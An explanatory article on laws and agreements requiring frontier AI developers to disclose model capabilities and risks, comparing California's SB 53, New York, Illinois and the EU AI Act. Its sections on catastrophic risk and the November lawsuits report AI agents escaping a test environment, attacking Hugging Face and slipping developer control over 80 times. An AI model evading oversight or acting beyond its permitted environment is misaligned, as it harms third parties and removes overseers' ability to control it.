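# Legal disclosure and reporting duties that limit secrecy about frontier AI capabilities

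## What a developer can keep secret about a model, and from whom

Disclosure duties for frontier AI are the laws and agreements that governments use to get developers to reveal what their models can do and what dangers they pose. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write, program and analyse across many fields.

Until 2025 such disclosure was almost entirely voluntary. The large developers published safety frameworks, in which they describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and system cards, the test reports that accompany a new model. Each company decided what to include. In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 53, the first American statute on the subject. At the start of the act, the legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online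 archive of AI laws). Several other governments have since written rules or made arrangements of their own, which differ considerably in what triggers disclosure and who receives it.

### Four secrets and five audiences

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in operating systems and uses them to break in without human help. The company could keep four things secret. The first is the model's existence. The second is feasibility, the fact that a machine can do this at all. The third is the capability level, meaning how often the model succeeds and against which systems, which developers usually report as a test score or a threshold crossed. The fourth is the method, meaning everything a rival would need to copy the model, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training recipe, data and architecture.

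A developer can disclose one of these secrets and keep another. It can announce a model by name and publish no test of its hacking ability, or describe a feat and decline to say which model performed it. Some disclosures also reveal other secrets. A published score shows that the capability is feasible and, normally, that the model exists. A rival can't learn from the score how to train a model that would match it, but may decide that the attempt is worth the money. Feasibility is probably the hardest of the four to keep secret, because any employee can reveal it in a sentence, whereas weights are large files on protected servers.

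The possible audiences for information about a model are the public, a regulator, a testing institute, customers and competitors. No disclosure law names competitors as its audience, but they can read whatever is public and can often buy access as customers, who learn a good deal about a model's capabilities by using it. A regulator can receive information that the public does not. For example, California exempts the reports that developers send to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) from the state's public records law. A testing institute receives the model itself and can run its own experiments. SB 53's duty to publish applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can give an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing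 anything.

Governments can also divide these audiences further. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, describes how the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it worried that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted its restrictions four days after that, although limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. The public knew throughout that Mythos 5 existed, but the chance to test its capabilities directly depended on the user's identity.

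### Silence is the default

Apart from specific duties, such as those a listed company owes its investors, neither American nor EU law requires a firm to announce what it has invented. Trade-secret law also protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who steals the information or breaks a promise to keep it confidential. Training recipes and weights easily fit this description. The fact that a certain approach works arguably fits it too, as long as nobody outside the firm knows.

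Trade secret law does not protect a developer against a rival who reaches the same result independently, and the protection ends if the developer publishes the secret. A developer that has made a breakthrough therefore has a commercial reason to say little about it, and may legally do so unless a specific duty requires disclosure. Even then, trade secrets keep some protection. SB 53, for instance, lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

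Even where a developer may stay silent, SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Which models, and which companies

The American state laws classify models by the number of operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) used to train them. Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold, even though no finished model with any capabilities exists yet. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety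 Measures Act* use the same figure.

The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and unlike California's, it does not settle a model's status by itself. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models that the AI Act presumes a model above the threshold to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A developer may contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

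A compute threshold measures capability only indirectly, but it lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply, and an outsider may be able to check the answer. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to weigh both considerations, among other factors, when it reviews the law's definitions each year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Because training methods improve, a model below the threshold may come to match one above it. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The department can recommend changes to the definitions, but the legislature must adopt them.

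The laws also distinguish developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers still have duties, but the civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to large ones. This leaves a gap, since a laboratory funded by investors could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still not count as large. New York's original bill would have covered such a laboratory because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, it counted any developer that spent $100 million or more on compute as large. The amended act uses California's revenue test instead.

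### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of what the state laws require a developer to reveal concerns "catastrophic risk", so the definition decides how much of a model's ability ever comes into view. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing at least one of the following:

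- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the toll and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader than the statute's. A model that guides someone through making a nerve agent that kills 60 people meets the test. A model that steals $200 million by hacking on its own does not, because the damage is too small. A faulty hospital scheduling program that causes 60 deaths does not meet it either, because the program does none of the three things listed. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal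 government and information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

Commercial upheaval is not on the list either. A model that put its developer two years ahead of every rival and destroyed the share value of a whole industry would not pose a catastrophic risk for those reasons alone, because SB 53 does not count loss of equity value as damage to property. The ability to do AI research matters under the act only so far as it leads to one of the three kinds of conduct. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is looser. The Commission describes it as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market.

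### The regimes side by side

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Other states have since adopted part of what California dropped. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

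The table lists these laws alongside the voluntary arrangements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models for their governments.

| Regime | In force | Who hears | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models; the public, for a summary of training content | Yes |
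| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The public; Cal OES | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The public; the state emergency management agency and the attorney general; an outside auditor | Yes |
| CAISI agreements | First agreements August 2024 | CAISI | No |
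| UK AISI arrangements | Institute founded November 2023 | UK AISI | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, then "trusted partners" | No |

The last column needs some care because, although the state laws bind, the federal government opposes much state regulation of AI. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for a model built for the government.

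Executive Order 14409, President Trump's order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, classifies models by cyber capability rather than compute. The White House's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of that capability and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners receive it. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Participation is voluntary, but the directive to Anthropic, which came no more than ten days after the order, was not, so the government may have other ways to compel developers that decline to cooperate. Bills in Congress would make some testing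 and reporting compulsory, but none has become law, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

### A company with two models

A hypothetical developer in California has $2 billion in yearly revenue and sells model A to customers in the United States and the EU. It has also trained model B, using 3×10^26 operations. B now does most of the company's AI research. It proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results. No customer has access to B. Six months later, the company releases a weaker version of it.

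B alone makes the company a frontier developer, however much compute A took to train, and the company's revenue makes it a large one. B's compute is three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. But several duties depend on something other than size. The company has not "deployed" B in SB 53's sense, because no third party can use it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*), and the company could try to describe B that way. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it may not apply to a model that never leaves California.

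All four secrets are at stake in B. Rivals may not know that the company has trained a model this large. They would especially want to know whether it can do most of a leading laboratory's research, and then how much of that work it does unaided and how the company built it. Customers who use the weaker version will learn what that version can do, which is only a lower bound on what the stronger one can do.

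The company's duties also depend on how it makes the weaker version. B's 3×10^26 operations count toward a fine-tuned copy, which is therefore plainly a frontier model under SB 53. A smaller model trained from scratch on B's answers might stay below the 10^26 threshold, in which case California would not require a transparency report for its release. The example assumes that the company releases a fine-tuned copy.

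## What developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering all of its frontier models and, no later than each model's release, a transparency report on that model. A smaller frontier developer must publish only a short version of the transparency report. Companies describe their own work in both documents, and no official approves the text before publication.

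### The safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. According to the text of the act in AGORA, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
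- applying safeguards in response to the test results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
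- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these procedures;
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight.

SB 53 specifies the topics a developer must cover but lets each company set its own policies on them. A developer can set its danger threshold very high and still comply, as long as it explains how it defines the threshold and tests for it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the act's flexibility makes it hard for readers to compare companies. A "high" level of hacking ability at one developer may not correspond to any level in another's framework.

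Only one of the ten items mentions what models can do, and it concerns the threshold. If a framework sets the threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, readers learn what the company considers dangerous, and perhaps that it thinks such a model is possible. The company does not have to say in the framework whether it already has one.

SB 53 requires a company to "comply with" its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Before the law, a company that ignored its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit under general consumer law. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and it can change it without anyone's consent, even to weaken a safeguard. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects a new model to cross an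 inconvenient threshold can therefore lawfully change its framework to avoid the restriction.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It may put all of this in a system card.

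Some lawyers describe the duty more broadly than the act does. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, lists the model's "capabilities, limitations" among the required contents of the transparency report, and the law firm O'Melveny also includes information about capabilities. Neither word appears in the act's own list for the report. The legislature found that more information about frontier AI capabilities would benefit public trust, but the duties it enacted cover capabilities only as they relate to catastrophic risk.

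A large developer could therefore release a model that proves theorems no mathematician has proved, or writes software at a tenth of the usual cost, without publishing anything about either ability. It must summarise the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, but the act does not require it to publish scores. For example, a company whose threshold for danger is 90% on a set of hacking tests could report that the model "did not reach our threshold", and a reader could not tell whether it scored 20% or 89%. The act does not define how much a summary must contain, so a court might find such a sentence inadequate. California considered requiring more, but the legislature dropped a duty to disclose testing when it narrowed SB 1047 into SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

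Of the four secrets, the report reveals the model's existence, because it must state a release date. It may also reveal feasibility, when a dangerous ability has crossed a threshold, and the capability level, but only as precisely as the company chooses. It doesn't have to include anything about method, not even the amount of computing power that brought the model under the law.

The developer also has some control over when a report is due. A small update does not trigger one, and the framework sets out how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. A series of modest updates could improve a model's abilities considerably without any one of them counting as substantial, though the developer would still have to apply its own published criteria honestly.

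### Summaries and redactions

The redaction clause lets a developer remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or because another law requires it. The developer must describe and justify each redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can give less detail where a fuller description would reveal the secret. The developer must keep the full text for five years. Nobody receives that text automatically, although the attorney general could demand it in an investigation.

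The stated grounds for withholding information are broad. A training recipe is plainly a trade secret, and a list of the flaws a model found in a bank's software raises both public safety and cybersecurity concerns. A capability score is a harder case, since a company might argue that it is commercially valuable because rivals don't know it. The developer first decides what it is necessary to withhold, and a court would review that decision only if the attorney general sued.

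In practice a developer may seldom need the clause, because it can write a shorter summary instead. A developer that writes "the model broke into 14 of 20 test networks, running [redacted for cybersecurity]" has to explain the redaction. One that writes "the model showed significant hacking ability, and we applied additional safeguards" discloses much less but has no redaction to explain. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer brief documents.

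### False statements and penalties

The main legal limit on selective reporting is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented, and are complying with, their frameworks. It applies beyond the two required documents, so a blog post or an executive's speech could breach it.

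A company does not make a false statement by staying silent, but a partial account can mislead. If a developer ran four tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and the model passed three but alarmed the testers in the fourth, a summary of only the first three would probably give readers a false picture. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a company whose honest test missed a danger, but it would do little for a company that knew of the fourth result.

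A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The act does not specify whether a month of delay is one violation or thirty. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty equals 0.2% of annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A first violation involving a $1 billion training run could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million.

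### What two system cards add

The large developers publish far more than SB 53 requires. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, each with a system card. The table sorts some of the cards' contents by whether a large developer must publish them.

| Content | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Status under SB 53 |
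|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Treated as "High" capability | Released with the stricter safeguards Anthropic uses against this risk | Summary required |
| Hacking | Treated as "High" capability, as a precaution | Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy to measure it well | Summary required where the framework covers it |
| Ability to do AI research | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold | Below Anthropic's threshold | Unclear |
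| Scores on individual danger tests | Published | Published | Volunteered, beyond a summary |
| Refusal of ordinary harmful requests | Published | Published | Volunteered |
| Scores in general reasoning and knowledge | Not a main subject of the card | Published at length | Volunteered |
| The model's possible welfare | Absent | Published | Volunteered |

The entry for AI research matters most for a developer that hopes to keep a breakthrough secret. Both companies' frameworks contain a threshold for this ability, and the transparency report must summarise assessments "of catastrophic risks" made under the framework. The act does not settle whether the summary must cover assessments of AI research ability. A lawyer could argue that it need not, because speeding up research is not itself one of the act's three kinds of dangerous conduct. The opposing argument is that the companies measure this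 ability because faster research could bring the other dangers closer.

A company's finding on this threshold depends heavily on the test it chooses. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff, and none thought that Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic volunteered these details. If it had reported only that the model was below the threshold, readers could not have weighed the claim, because they would not have known that it was based on the opinions of 16 employees.

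Voluntary disclosure also carries legal risk. The attorney general can examine whether a company's published claims about a catastrophic risk were misleading, and a short summary contains fewer claims to examine than a detailed account. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before they make voluntary commitments and to check them against their duties under state law. Competition for customers encourages disclosure, since developers like to advertise good scores, but it gives them little reason to publish bad ones.

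### What New York, Illinois and the EU require

New York's RAISE Act will require much the same public documents from 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The amended act stays close to California's approach and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main institutional addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and report on them every year. A specialised office may notice a missing or evasive document sooner than an attorney general who must enforce all of state law.

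Illinois adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties and how far they took part in assessing a model, but the developer can lawfully report that they took no part. An Illinois auditor with access to internal records can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the published summary matches the results. This addresses the main weakness of such summaries, that readers cannot check them. But a company may fully follow a weak framework, and the auditor cannot make that framework stronger.

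The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The Commission issued a template in July 2025 under which providers name the large public datasets they used, describe licensed and privately obtained data in more general terms, and list the internet domains from which they took the most material. The template also covers synthetic data, which is training material generated by other AI models. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

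The training-data summary that the EU requires mainly helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work. It gives no test results, and two models trained on the same websites can differ greatly in ability, because ability also depends on computing power, architecture and any training after the first run. The EU therefore requires developers to publish a little about their methods, which SB 53 does not, and almost nothing about how capable their models are. Developers send the detailed information about risks to the AI Office.

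### Who complies

California's SB 53 does not create a register of frontier developers, and the annual state reports that begin in 2027 will cover safety incidents and reports from employees, but not missing frameworks. If a company has no framework on its website, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law without knowing how much computing power it used and what it earned, and private companies often publish neither figure. The best-known developers have all published some form of framework, though a published framework may still be inadequate.

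The first prominent allegation of a breach came within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California's new AI law* (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The dispute concerned OpenAI's own framework, which provides for extra safeguards against misbehaviour by models that are highly capable in hacking. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in hacking, but it read the requirement as applying only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and it believed this one could not.

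The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that. According to Fortune, an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI said it was confident of its compliance. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

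The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published both a threshold and its judgement of the model. If OpenAI's framework had been vaguer, there would have been nothing to accuse it of. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. But before finding a violation, a court would have to interpret an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI wrote, and decide whether a mistaken but reasonable reading amounts to a failure to comply.

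### The November lawsuits

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026. The case followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53.

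Some of the accusations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and points to the technical reports it has published since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

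The older laws give the state several advantages over SB 53. Under SB 53, the attorney general can obtain only penalties, and only for the breaches the act lists. In the November suit, he also wants court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits. He seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum, but a misleading statement that reached many people may count as many violations. The state also does not have to prove that a statement concerned "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 narrowly defines it. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

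The investigation also revealed information that the publication duties had not. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The public learned the figure from the lawsuit. The state still complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A subpoena can obtain more information than a duty to publish, but the state has to know enough to send one, and the recipient can resist.

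Four nonprofit groups filed a broader case in the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also invokes the older statute. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties. Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' and their leaders' own statements about the dangers of AI, including a warning in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to warn investors of such risks. If plaintiffs can use those warnings to show that a company knew its products were dangerous, lawyers will want to word all other risk disclosures carefully.

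OpenAI has called for strengthening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would add a duty about how developers run experiments to a law that mostly governs documents.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Companies can raise two constitutional objections to a U.S. law that requires them to publish information. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property.

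Under the First Amendment, whether a state can require a company to disclose something depends largely on what the company must say. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised contingency fees to disclose that clients might still owe costs. A state may generally require a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. A model's release date and supported languages easily qualify. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because those reports made the companies take positions on disputed subjects.

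An opponent of SB 53 could argue that a risk assessment is closer to the second case, since experts disagree about whether AI poses catastrophic risks and how to measure them. California could reply that each company describes its own procedures in its own words, may set its own thresholds, and need not endorse any view held by the state. The burden also looks small because several developers published such frameworks voluntarily before the law existed. California seems to have the stronger argument on the framework. Its argument is weaker on the summaries of risk, because a company must discuss catastrophic risk from AI even if it thinks the whole concept is mistaken.

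The trade-secret objection has already led to a lawsuit against a different California law, AB 2013. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) explains that this law requires developers to publish information about their training data from 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI products generally, including small ones, and requires details such as the sources of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

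In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), its main decision on the subject, the Supreme Court held that disclosing a pesticide maker's secret data could be a taking of the company's property if the government had promised to keep the data confidential. A company that handed over data knowing that the law permitted disclosure had no such claim. AB 2013 has no redaction clause for trade secrets, so xAI can at least argue that it must choose between obeying the law and keeping its secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which makes the act a weaker source of information but does much to protect it in court.

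### Federal preemption after the elections

The federal government threatens the state laws more than either constitutional objection does. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws cannot itself repeal a state statute, but Congress can displace one, as can an agency using powers Congress gave it, and a court can strike one down. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI, all of which Bonta opposed.

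The November 2026 elections made a sweeping preemption statute less likely. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, which would let California keep stricter rules. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes.

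The Democrats cannot enact such a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. The most likely result for the next two years may therefore be that Congress neither preempts nor replaces the state laws. The federal government can still challenge them in court, whichever party controls Congress.

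State legislatures face fewer obstacles. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, so other states may well copy California, New York or Illinois. Several similar laws would add more paperwork than disclosure, because one detailed system card could satisfy most of them. A state law that required scores or an account of general capabilities would have a larger effect, because anything a company publishes in one state is available in the others.

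### The release of the weaker version

The hypothetical company did not have to publish a transparency report for the six months when it used model B only inside the laboratory. It did have to publish a framework with a section on internal use, but that section could describe the company's general approach without naming B.

The company must publish the report when it releases the fine-tuned copy. The report must state the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. These assessments concern the model that the company is deploying. The list does not require the company to name the parent model, disclose the 3×10^26 operations used to train it, or compare the two models. If fine-tuning removed B's most dangerous hacking skills, the summary might truthfully report a modest result.

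The company has to be more careful with everything else it publishes. "This model remains below our threshold for AI research" could be true of the released copy. "None of our models can carry out research independently" would be false because of the undisclosed model, B, and probably material if the framework treats that ability as a route to catastrophe. A vaguer sentence, such as "we are not close to automating research", could mislead just as much. The company would be safest making statements only about the released model. A breach would cost it at most $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of its yearly revenue, and the attorney general would first have to find out that B existed.

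New York's duties will apply to the copy once the company offers it there after 1 January 2027, and the Illinois auditor could see more from 2028. In the EU, the company must publish a summary of the copy's training content, which will describe datasets and websites. If the company had instead trained a smaller model on B's answers, it could have had to disclose in the summary's section on synthetic data that another model produced them. That approach avoids California's transparency report, but the EU summary might have revealed that B exists.

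Of these rules, only the proposed federal ones on recursive self-improvement are aimed directly at B's research, and Congress has not passed them.

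## What developers must tell the EU's AI Office

In the EU, a developer gives a regulator most of what it knows about a powerful model, in confidence. The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to notify the European Commission of the model, keep technical documentation on it, and assess and reduce its risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises this work. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, sets out documents and deadlines for meeting the Act's general duty to manage risk.

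| What the developer provides | When | Who receives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | European Commission | Article 52 |
| Technical documentation | On request | AI Office and national authorities | Article 53 |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | When another company builds on the model | That company | Article 53 |
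| Summary of training content | By release in the EU | The public | Article 53 |
| Safety and Security Framework | Within weeks of the notification | AI Office | Code of Practice |
| Model Report | By release in the EU | AI Office | Code of Practice |

### Notification before training ends

A developer must notify the Commission of any model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The text in force, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires notice within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

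The duty to notify the Commission can arise before the model exists. According to the Act's preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* prints beside the articles, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office prepare for the release, which matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights, because safeguards are hard to add afterwards. The law firm Steptoe reports that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computing power before it starts a large training run and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

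Suppose a company approves the budget on 1 March for a training run of 5×10^25 operations that will begin on 1 May. On a strict reading, it knows on 1 March that the model will qualify, so the notice is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training starts. The company could argue that budgets change and that it knows nothing for certain until the run is under way, but under the guidelines that argument is hard to make once the run is about to begin.

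The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of computing power. It can't include what the model can do, because at that stage there is no model to test. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to notify the AI Office again when training ends and it learns what the model can do.

The EU also counts computing power more broadly than California, because its total includes the operations used to generate synthetic data. If a developer uses 4×10^24 operations to train a small model and 7×10^24 to generate its training data with a larger model, the small model's total is 1.1×10^25, just over the threshold. The preamble is unclear on whether the operations used to train the larger model also count. If they did, almost any model trained on a frontier model's answers would exceed the threshold.

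A developer that contests the classification presents its arguments in the notification, and if the Commission rejects them, the model keeps the classification. If the Commission designates a model itself, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and must then give new reasons.

### The technical file

Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation up to date and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks, under the European Commission's *Article 53*. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents:

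- the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters;
- the training process, with the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer obtained and selected it;
- the computing power used, the training time and the energy consumption.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also describe in detail its evaluations and their results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning.

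This file describes much of the training method and all the capabilities the developer has measured, which is far more than SB 53 requires. A rival who obtained it would lack the weights but would know a good deal about how to train a similar model. The Commission can also adopt rules on how to measure computing power and energy use, so that different companies' figures are comparable.

The duty's weakness is that the developer must have the file ready but only has to provide it "upon request". The AI Office can't request the file for a model it doesn't know about. For systemic-risk models, the notification requirement is supposed to solve that problem.

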